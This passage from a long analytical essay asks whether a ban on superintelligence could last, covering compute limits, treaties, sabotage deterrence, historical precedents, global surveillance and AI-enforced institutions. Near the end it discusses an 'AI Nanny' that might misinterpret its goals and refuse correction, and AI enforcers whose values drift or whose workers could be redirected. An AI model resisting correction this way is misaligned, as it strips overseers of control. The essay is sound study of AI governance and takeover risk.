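They also worry that progress may come in jumps. They use an estimate that the transformer reduced the computation needed 7.2-fold, which equals almost two years of progress at a threefold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, or about four years of progress at that rate. A coalition that steadily lowered its computing limits might have no warning of such a jump.

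Scher and colleagues think that alternatives to deep learning, the method behind current AI that uses large neural networks, would probably need far less computation. They admit that their draft treaty would fail if such an alternative succeeded. Evidence that past gains depended on scale can't rule this out, because it comes from deep learning. The draft therefore allows the coalition to restrict research into other approaches too.

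That ban would be the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of them are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could interview the best-known researchers and reward whistleblowers, but they would be much less likely to notice a few people working on an unfamiliar idea with ordinary computers.

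### How long do the authors expect a halt to last?

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration and want it to last as long as necessary, but concede that this "may not be practical". In 2025 they judged that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that the longer governments waited, the less effective it would be, because methods would improve and chips would become more widespread. They also expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds despite the treaty against the risk of ending it and building superintelligence themselves.

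Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, especially if it tightened its limits on computation over time. But he calls the difficulty of restricting research a serious and potentially fatal barrier to a halt lasting decades. Safety research could make the problem worse, because countries that share their methods for others to check may also help secret projects.

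He concludes that never building superintelligence won't be an option, because any real attempt at restraint will be too imperfect. In a note he adds that competition over algorithms limits how long a halt can last "unless it caps or peters out". The estimates above don't rule out that exception. If AI systems keep improving methods severalfold a year on hardware that inspectors can't find, no fixed limit on computation will last more than a decade or two. If a halt slows progress to a few per cent a year and hidden chips wear out faster than that, the halt will become technically easier to maintain, and whether it lasts will depend mainly on whether governments keep enforcing it.

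## Could separate states keep a ban in force indefinitely?

Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. In a footnote, he describes a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, about whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI first. On this reasoning, AI+ would be dangerous for the United States, but far more dangerous if China, say, built it.

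Shulman (2011) describes the same conflict. States might restrain AI because it is risky, but a lead in AI could bring an overwhelming military advantage, which gives them a reason to race. The West Point argument also assumes that the rival will build AI whatever the United States does. If the rival would stop too, the United States would not fall behind by holding back.

### When restraint supports itself

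Carlsmith shows how much depends on that assumption with an example in which two countries could each build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the eventual chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the other two.

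If the rival will rush, you have a strong reason to rush too, since finishing first lowers the risk and improves the outcome. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent.

Whether a government would accept that extra risk depends on how much it wants to lead. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world the rival leads at 0.2 and a shared order at 0.6. Suppose also that if both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The government's expected values are then:

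| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| **Government rushes** | 0.50 | 0.29 |

With these values, each side's best choice is always to do what its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but only a hare if they hunt alone. Both sides holding back and both rushing are stable outcomes, or equilibria, because neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

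Now suppose the government thinks a rival-led world is no better than extinction, and values a shared order at 0.5. Mutual restraint is then worth only 0.45, so the government does better by rushing even if the rival holds back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries prefer mutual restraint to a race, which is worth 0.25, but neither would hold back. If each government values a shared order at the average of a world it leads and a world its rival leads, the game becomes a stag hunt once each values a rival-led world at more than about 0.11.

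*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it resembles a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. Carlsmith is more cautious and says only that people shouldn't assume the incentives favour racing.

Even in a stag hunt, a government facing the values in the table should hold back only if it is at least 84 per cent confident that its rival will too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, says that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, and thinks that enforceable limits could provide this confidence without trust.

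*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a leader and a laggard. In its model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the result depends mainly on how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be. Both states pause if both think it bad enough, and both race if neither does, with the temptation to race strongest when they are nearly level. Otherwise, they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner would gain less, or if the states are unsure that anyone can build superintelligence.

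### Why a stable balance may not stay stable

An equilibrium is stable only while the players, their beliefs and their payoffs stay the same. In the table, mutual restraint is worth just 0.04 more than rushing against a restrained rival. If safety research cut a rushing government's own risk from 50 to 40 per cent, rushing against a restrained rival would be worth 0.60, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma. Safety research could therefore end a ban while superintelligence was still far from safe.

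Governments also change. Carlsmith points out that a leader who doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead regardless of what the rival does, and may not even want both sides to slow down. Suppose each of two countries gets a new leader every five years, and each new leader has a 5 per cent chance of being such a leader. The chance that neither country has one for a century is about 13 per cent. A country's policy can reverse quickly. For example, the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change, rejoined it, and then decided to leave again within about a decade.

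The number of players may grow as better methods make superintelligence cheaper to build. If a government needs to be 84 per cent confident that all the others will hold back, and is 99 per cent confident in each one independently, it can tolerate at most 17 others.

A long ban also affects who is ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. But an agreement that lets China catch up would leave the two countries nearly level, and according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that is when the temptation to race is strongest. Negotiators would have to offer the trailing country something other than a chance to catch up, or make cheating so difficult that the gap no longer mattered.

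### A treaty of unlimited duration

A treaty can help countries trust each other by letting them check on each other. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but the coalition could still take protective action against it, so leaving would not permit it to build superintelligence. Members could also use their intelligence agencies to watch countries that had never joined.

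Inspections would work roughly as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members with credible evidence of forbidden work at a site could request an inspection. If the Executive Council agreed by consensus, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification programmes, with full access to the treaty body's data. It would also protect whistleblowers by cancelling any confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offering asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues think this matters because spies may be unable to see what happens inside military facilities, and some people who work there may themselves fear superintelligence.

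The law would be a lesser obstacle to keeping a ban in force indefinitely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains that under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. The UN Charter is an example. Such a treaty could still end if every member agreed. A member might also try to leave by arguing that circumstances had changed fundamentally, for example because a country outside the treaty now had a realistic chance of building more advanced AI.

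But a country can break a treaty that it has no right to leave. Finke assumes that members can't shut down each other's AI infrastructure, so the main penalty for breaking the treaty would be damage to a country's reputation. If governments have no legal way out, they may be more likely to cheat when they change their minds. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely resume. Members could then extend the agreement for two years, and any of them could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond to a new competitor.

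An easy exit from the treaty would suit a temporary ban much better than a permanent one. It may persuade more countries to join, but it also gives each of them a regular opportunity to leave. A treaty with no exit avoids this, but fewer countries may sign it, and those that don't are free to build the banned AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, calls for a halt that would withstand short-term changes in domestic politics better than the Iran nuclear deal did. The United States left that deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it. The paper suggests lengthening the breakout time, perhaps by dismantling part of the AI chip supply chain, to give other countries longer to respond to a violation. It also warns that central control of computing could lead to authoritarian government.

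Even they don't want the halt to be permanent. They would lift it once people had justified confidence that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe, and they imagine an international project carefully developing AI in the meantime. A successful halt would postpone an intelligence explosion until people could control it or had decided against it for some other reason.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

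States that can't agree on a treaty might still stop each other by force. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of Scale AI) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might lose control of the AI or use it to dominate everyone else. It would start with covert operations or cyberattacks and, if these failed, attack the data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to start building superintelligence.

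MAIM doesn't require an agreement, so it could restrain a country that would never join a treaty. But it works only if rivals can find and damage a project, and if at least one state capable of doing so wants to stop it. Barnett and Scher note that even if the United States and China credibly promised not to seek dominance over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons. A state that would sabotage a project only to prevent domination would then have no reason to act.

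According to Barnett and Scher, the system works only if states can see each other's projects and sabotage them before they reach their goal. If states take three months to notice a violation and another month to disable the project, they have plenty of time when the breakout time is 18 months, but too little when it is three.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that monitoring rivals' progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop progress. Abecassis also thinks that AI systems designing their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react.

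In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections have this process taking months or years. They also think inexact red lines can be useful. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the threshold. They propose treating fully autonomous AI research as a clear reason for sabotage, and using inspections and regular talks to agree on earlier warning signs.

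Another dispute is whether MAIM can be as stable as nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two with a simple model. Let V be the value of winning a nuclear war, I the cost of attacking, D the damage from retaliation, and π the chance that a first strike prevents retaliation by destroying the enemy's weapons. Attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. For example, if I is 1 and D is 100, V must exceed 102 when π is 0.5, and 910 when π is 0.1. Reliable retaliation therefore makes an attack unattractive even if victory would be very valuable.

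In a race to build an AI that can dominate everyone else, nobody could retaliate against the winner. If the winner lost control of the AI, the loser would suffer too, so that danger wouldn't give the loser any extra leverage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also argues that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as an obvious red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because states would disable the project before it succeeded. This answers the objection about retaliation, but it means that MAIM depends on states detecting the project in time and sabotaging it successfully.

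Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, also object that the threat of sabotage may not add much of a penalty, because a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or its rivals sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined country, because protecting a project against attack would take money and time away from research and would reveal the country's intentions.

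Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can delay a determined state but may not stop it. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme, until defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, widely believed to be the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A data centre for superintelligence would probably be easier to detect than a centrifuge hall, at least while AI needs so much computation, but saboteurs would have to succeed every time to keep a ban in force indefinitely.

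Keeping a ban in force may become harder. Barnett and Scher worry that each side will strengthen its defences until no methods of sabotage remain, which would make the system unstable in the long run. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is better than racing, but warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

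Permanent prevention requires an annual failure rate that falls quickly, but these changes would make the rate rise. A deterrence system that starts with a 1 per cent annual failure rate has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 50 years if the rate stays constant. If the rate grows by a twentieth of its value each year, the chance is about 12 per cent.

Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold "for some years" until states can move to a verifiable system, but they don't expect it to last indefinitely. They argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, so deterrence could prepare the way for a treaty. Barnett and Scher also hope for a transition to an agreement. Deterrence and a treaty may therefore end up much alike, with inspectors looking for violations and governments ready to disable whatever the inspectors find.

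### How long have treaties lasted?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known attempt to make a limit on a powerful technology permanent. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it either for a fixed period or indefinitely (United Nations, 1995). On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included principles for disarmament (Acronym Institute, 1995). Members wanted consensus rather than just a majority on such an important decision, according to Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*.

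Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their right to leave when it was extended indefinitely. In 1993, after international inspectors asked to examine suspected nuclear sites, North Korea announced its withdrawal, then suspended it one day before it was due to take effect. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Other governments failed to prevent the test even though inspectors had found signs of cheating more than a decade earlier.

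North Korea is the only country that has left the NPT. Other countries built nuclear weapons while outside the treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, four years after the treaty came into force, and Pakistan and South Africa later built weapons. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991.

The NPT has still achieved a great deal. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today there are nine. But a ban on superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building even one. If a country outside the ban succeeded as quickly as India did, the ban would fail after four years.

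The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, shows that a country can break a treaty without leaving it. The Soviet Union was a member from the start, but it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

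The Soviet Union had therefore hidden most of the programme for at least 14 years, longer than any of the breakout times considered so far. The convention had no inspectors, so this is weak evidence against a treaty that has them. Pasechnik's defection supports Scher and colleagues' case for protecting whistleblowers, but it came late enough to show that a huge workforce can keep a secret for a long time.

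Treaties between the two largest nuclear powers have ended through withdrawal or expiry. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, had no end date. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that the Cold War was over and that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. New START, which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

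Finke considers these arms treaties among the closest parallels to a limit on AI, but an expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors could count missiles in their silos, and one extra missile would not have decided a war.

The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. If states made those treaties at a steady rate, the average treaty had been in force for about 30 years, so there was roughly one withdrawal for every hundred years that a treaty was in force. Many withdrawals were routine, such as when countries left an old labour convention to join a newer one, and most treaties survive when one member leaves. A single withdrawal from a ban on superintelligence could matter much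 more, but only if the country that left was able to build superintelligence and the others failed to stop it. The figures also leave out countries that cheated without leaving.

### Technologies that people have held back

People have sometimes avoided a technology without a strong treaty. In 1997 scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 Chinese researchers reported cloning monkeys. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although the UN's 2005 declaration against human cloning isn't legally binding. National laws, professional disapproval and the high risk of miscarriage and deformity have been enough to prevent it so far.

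Similar restraints on editing the genes of human embryos failed much sooner. Many countries prohibited creating babies with edited genes, and most scientists thought it was far too dangerous. But in November 2018, about six years after researchers introduced the CRISPR method, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used it to edit the genes of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody has openly repeated the experiment. The penalty may have discouraged others, but it came after the twins were born. A penalty after an intelligence explosion would also come too late to prevent it, and perhaps nobody would be able to impose one.

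Tokugawa Japan's restriction of firearms, which Dafoe uses as an example, lasted much longer, for about 200 years. Historians have questioned how complete it was, because regional lords kept guns in their armouries and farmers used them to protect crops from animals. But Japan did stop keeping pace with Europe in developing guns. When Commodore Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854, the Tokugawa government signed a treaty opening two ports. The government fell in 1868.

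Japan's policy shows that one government can restrict a useful weapon for generations. It is much weaker evidence that rival states can do so together, because for most of the period one family ruled the whole country and faced no serious foreign threat.

| Restraint | How long it held | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Four years until a country outside it tested a device, 33 until a member left | Nine countries have nuclear weapons |
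| Biological Weapons Convention | Broken from the start | A member cheated in secret |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 30 years | A member withdrew |
| New START | 15 years | It expired |
| Human cloning | At least 29 years | No known case |
| Editing the genes of babies | About six years | One scientist broke the rules |
| Tokugawa limits on firearms | About 200 years | Foreign powers ended Japan's isolation |

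None of these cases has lasted long enough to show whether a ban could be permanent. Even the restraint on human cloning, which has no known violation, is weak evidence. If it had a 10 per cent chance of failing each year, it would still have about a one in 20 chance of lasting 29 years. Japan's two centuries are stronger evidence, but people cite the case because it lasted unusually long, and the many restraints that failed quickly are easier to forget.

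Many of the technologies also offered governments little advantage. Cloning a child gives a country no obvious power, and biological weapons are difficult to control on a battlefield. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because many countries that could have built them chose not to. But some of those countries relied on a nuclear ally for protection, and no country could rely on an ally's superintelligence if nobody was allowed to have one. A closer precedent would be a technology that several rival powers expected to be decisive but all gave up before anyone had built it, and none of the cases above fits that description.

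## Could a world authority, or AI itself, enforce a permanent ban?

Treaties fail because states leave them, cheat or never join. If a single authority governed the whole world, there would be no independent states to race ahead of it.

A world authority that could enforce a permanent ban would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single agent in charge at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

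Bostrom suggests that security technologies might make a singleton "perpetually stable". But he defines a singleton as able to defeat every threat to itself, so a permanent ban would depend on whether any real government could get that power and keep it. Even a perfectly secure government might change its mind about superintelligence.

Bostrom considers it a serious danger that a singleton has no rivals to force it to reform. But the lack of rivals would also help it maintain a ban, because no outside power could end the ban the way foreign pressure ended Japan's isolation.

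### Surveillance of everyone

A world authority would still have to stop small groups from building superintelligence in secret. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes the policing this might take. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use the bomb whatever the punishment, so the police would have to stop every attempt in advance.

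Bostrom blames our exposure to black balls on what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. He thinks it would be hard to change enough people's motives, so a general solution would need both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

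Bostrom imagines a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI programs classify what the wearer is doing as it happens. If something looks suspicious, a human officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Encryption would not hide anything, because the cameras could record what people typed. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

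Bostrom doesn't recommend building this system. He leaves open whether there is any technology that would, by default, destroy the civilization that invents it, and says that a full judgement would have to weigh strong objections that he barely discusses. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He also suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system can operate. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he accepts that this could make oppression more likely.

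Hardly anyone wants private citizens to own nuclear bombs, but many people might oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence because they want a superintelligence that could cure their diseases, especially after centuries without an AI disaster. Bostrom also wants policing that would make it safe to keep developing technology, whereas a permanent ban would use the same powers to stop one kind of development forever.

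AI research is also harder to recognise than bomb-making. Suppose 100 people in a world of eight billion are secretly working on superintelligence, and the software flags one innocent person in a thousand each year. Officers would have to find the 100 among eight million false alarms. If each case took one working day, this would require about 36,000 officers, which a world government could easily afford.

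A world authority's inspectors would need to know enough about AI to tell a dangerous idea from ordinary programming. The authority would have to teach each new generation of inspectors much of the knowledge it forbids, and any of them might misuse it. If it let that knowledge be lost, its inspectors might not notice when somebody rediscovered it.

### How long have states lasted?

Nobody has governed the whole world, so the closest evidence comes from states and empires. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman studied 41 ancient empires and found that they lasted about 220 years on average. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential distribution, so an old empire was as likely to fail in any given year as a young one.

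This implies a failure rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. A world authority with the same rate would have an even chance of lasting about 150 years and a 1 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If humanity's risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, the authority would have about an 18 per cent chance of outlasting humanity.

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, analyses hundreds of premodern states and finds that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries, then levelled off. Possible reasons include environmental damage, growing inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. A permanent ban would need a failure rate that falls with age, and neither study found one.

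Unlike these states, a world authority would have no neighbours to conquer it. If foreign conquest had caused half of the collapses in Arbesman's data, removing it would halve the failure rate and give the authority an even chance of lasting about 300 years. The internal causes of collapse would remain, and some might get worse. Bostrom warns that a special interest group could capture a world government, or that its bureaucracy could become rigid and its policies drift from the public interest.

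A ban might outlast the government that introduced it. China's civil service examinations lasted from about 605 to 1905, although several dynasties fell during that time. But after the Mongols conquered southern China in 1279, they did not hold the examinations again until 1315. The examinations recovered from this 36-year break, but a ban on superintelligence could not recover if somebody built a superintelligence during a similar break.

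The collapse of the Soviet Union shows how dangerous such a break could be. Bostrom notes that the plotters of the attempted coup in August 1991 at one point had all three of the country's nuclear briefcases. By the end of the year the state had broken up, leaving nuclear weapons in four new countries. Three of them had given up their weapons by 1996, partly because the United States offered money and security assurances. If a world authority broke up, its successors would have no outside power to help them restore control.

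### Could AI stop the decay?

Past governments depended on people, who age, die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these weaknesses. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal, such as enforcing a ban on certain weapons, for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

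The institution would first have to preserve its goal exactly. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote them how to fill those gaps once they have died. An AI system that understood the goal in detail could answer questions about new cases, and the institution could keep identical copies of it in many places to guard against corruption. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks. If the institution trusts the majority of three copies, the chance of an error falls to about 0.03 per cent. With 11 copies, it is less than one in a billion.

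Even perfectly copied AI systems could change, because they have to keep learning about the world and what they learn might alter their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for important decisions the institution could start fresh copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders, and see whether they agreed. Other systems could supervise those that had been working for a long time and regularly reset them to an earlier state. A very cautious institution could also forbid any philosophical discussion that might change its values.

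AI could also deal with the problem of leadership succession. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has written about totalitarian government, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But keeping rulers alive might not help much on its own. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

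Machines that replaced soldiers and officials could make a bigger difference. Coups usually need the support, or at least the inaction, of people the government depends on. A government whose army, police and power stations ran on loyal AI systems would not depend on such people. It could also build enough of these systems to far outnumber any potential rebels.

The institution would not have to be completely secure from the start, because it could first make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to make itself stable for centuries. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control in its first 50 years, a 1 per cent chance in the next 500, a 0.1 per cent chance in the 5,000 after that, and so on. It would then have about an 89 per cent chance of never losing control. Permanent prevention requires a failure rate that falls rapidly like this, and no human government is known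 to have achieved one.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill also argues that events this century could have effects that never fade. Besides AI-enforced institutions, he discusses people who could live indefinitely or deliberately prevent their own values from changing. Either ability could help a ban last, because its supporters might otherwise die or change their minds.

### Objections to permanent institutions

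Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing goals and resisting outside attack are solid, but they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. They also assume that someone has worked out how to give AI systems the intended goals, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Making many copies of an AI system protects against random damage, but a misleading argument or cyberattack that corrupts one copy may corrupt all the others, because they are identical. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need, because centralised power might make worldwide attacks possible.

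Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lead to societies that last for billions of years, but he calls his own discussion of this possibility "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. Robin Hanson, one of his critics, has argued that large systems such as software, companies and empires tend to rot as people keep adapting them. A newer competitor usually replaces the rotten system, but a world government would have no competitors. An institution that never changed might avoid rotting, as long as its surroundings also stayed the same.

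Banning superintelligence would make it difficult for a world authority to remain stable. Finnveden and colleagues expect societies to become more stable once people have invented all the major technologies, because no new invention would then upset the balance of power. But reaching that point might take far longer without superintelligence. The authority would have to either cope with new inventions for many more centuries or stop most other research as well.

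These arguments concern what is possible much more than what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if there is a fixed chance every year of entering a permanently stable state, society will eventually enter one. But superintelligence might arrive first. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion and a 0.25 per cent chance of a permanent ban, the ban would come first only one time in five.

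### The AI Nanny

Chalmers thought that AI+ systems might block the path to superintelligence, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel has proposed building one for that purpose. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel 2011) describes a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence or doing anything that most people would oppose.

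Goertzel's AI Nanny would block technologies that threatened its work, but it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He hopes people would have learned how to create superintelligence safely by then. If they hadn't, they could restart the Nanny for another couple of centuries. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012), he considers a version designed to prevent superintelligence permanently.

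Chalmers objects that a Nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. By the time its designers finished, somebody else would probably have built a more intelligent system that the Nanny could not control. He thinks an enormous joint project might avoid this, but that one breakaway group could ruin it. The objection would be weaker if a world authority had already stopped all other projects. Goertzel accepts that installing a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government, either through cooperation between the most powerful governments or through one group imposing it on everyone else.

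Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems involved in making a friendly superintelligence, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*. If so, a ban meant to give people time to solve those problems could not rely on a Nanny until most of them had been solved. Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic about AI enforcers in general. They argue that a dominant institution could use systems of only human-level intelligence, and could use slow and expensive safety methods because it would have no competitors. Their argument gives less support to Goertzel's Nanny, which would be well above human level.

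Goertzel concedes that the Nanny might misinterpret its goals and refuse to be corrected. He also imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw in the plan just after the Nanny takes control, when it is too late to undo, and his only answer is "Oops."

### An enforcer that needs what it forbids

Goertzel's Nanny would itself be AI+, so it could enforce a ban on AI++ but not on the AI+ that people would have to build first. The institutions in *AGI and Lock-in* have the same limit because they depend on roughly human-level AI. The most durable enforcers could therefore stop the last step towards superintelligence, but only after people had taken the earlier ones.

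Using an AI to enforce the ban permanently would still count as preventing an intelligence explosion. But something else would have to hold back AI++ while people built the enforcer. Relying on treaties during that time would be dangerous, because anyone with human-level AI could use it to do AI research. A group that broke a treaty might then reach AI++ much sooner than it could without that help.

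The danger would continue after the enforcer was running. To show that constant surveillance is possible, Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI system to watch each person. They estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. They expect the price to fall a great deal, and they think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

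But even if the chips were cheap, the system would need an enormous number of them. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each watcher, it would perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations every second, while Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow only 10²⁴ for an entire training run. The authority would own the world's largest collection of forbidden equipment, along with billions of AI workers capable of using it. A corrupt official, or a faction that no longer believed in the ban, could cause an intelligence explosion by giving those workers a different task.

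Designers could reduce this risk by making chips that run only one approved model, or by requiring several independent groups to authorise any change. These measures would slow misuse, but they would have to work for as long as the enforcer existed.

### Would narrow AI be enough?

An authority could avoid the problem by using only narrow AI, which handles particular tasks such as recognising faces or tracking chips. Bostrom's freedom tags work roughly this way, with software finding suspicious behaviour and people deciding how to respond. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas would be enough to make an institution extremely stable.

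Narrow AI could help people enforce a ban by finding secret data centres, but people would still be in charge, and the AI could not make their successors want to close the centres it found.

| Threat to the ban | Human officials with narrow AI | Human-level AI enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret research | Software can flag it, but experts have to judge it | AI systems can judge it themselves |
| Coup or revolt | Soldiers and officials can still change sides | Loyal machines can replace them |
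| Succession | Each generation has to support the ban | The original systems can stay in charge |
| Drift of values | Education and laws can slow it | Fresh copies can check for it |
| Loss of skill | Experts have to keep training new ones | Stored systems can preserve it |
| Misuse of the enforcer's AI | The AI would be of limited help in building superintelligence | The AI could do much of the work |

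One compromise would be an AI system that was good at policing but bad at AI research. However, it might need to understand AI research to recognise a new way of building superintelligence. Limiting that knowledge would make the system safer to own but also easier to fool.

Chalmers doubts that a world with only limited AI would stay stable in the long run. He expects people to eventually create systems with abilities like ours, if only by emulating a human brain. A ban that relied on narrow AI would therefore also have to cover brain emulation, which might mean restricting neuroscience.

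Narrow AI could still be useful for a long time. If it helped a human government reduce its failure rate from 0.45 to 0.1 per cent a year, the government would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700 years. But a permanent ban would need the rate to keep falling, and there is little reason to expect that when the causes of failure are human.

### Should a ban be permanent?

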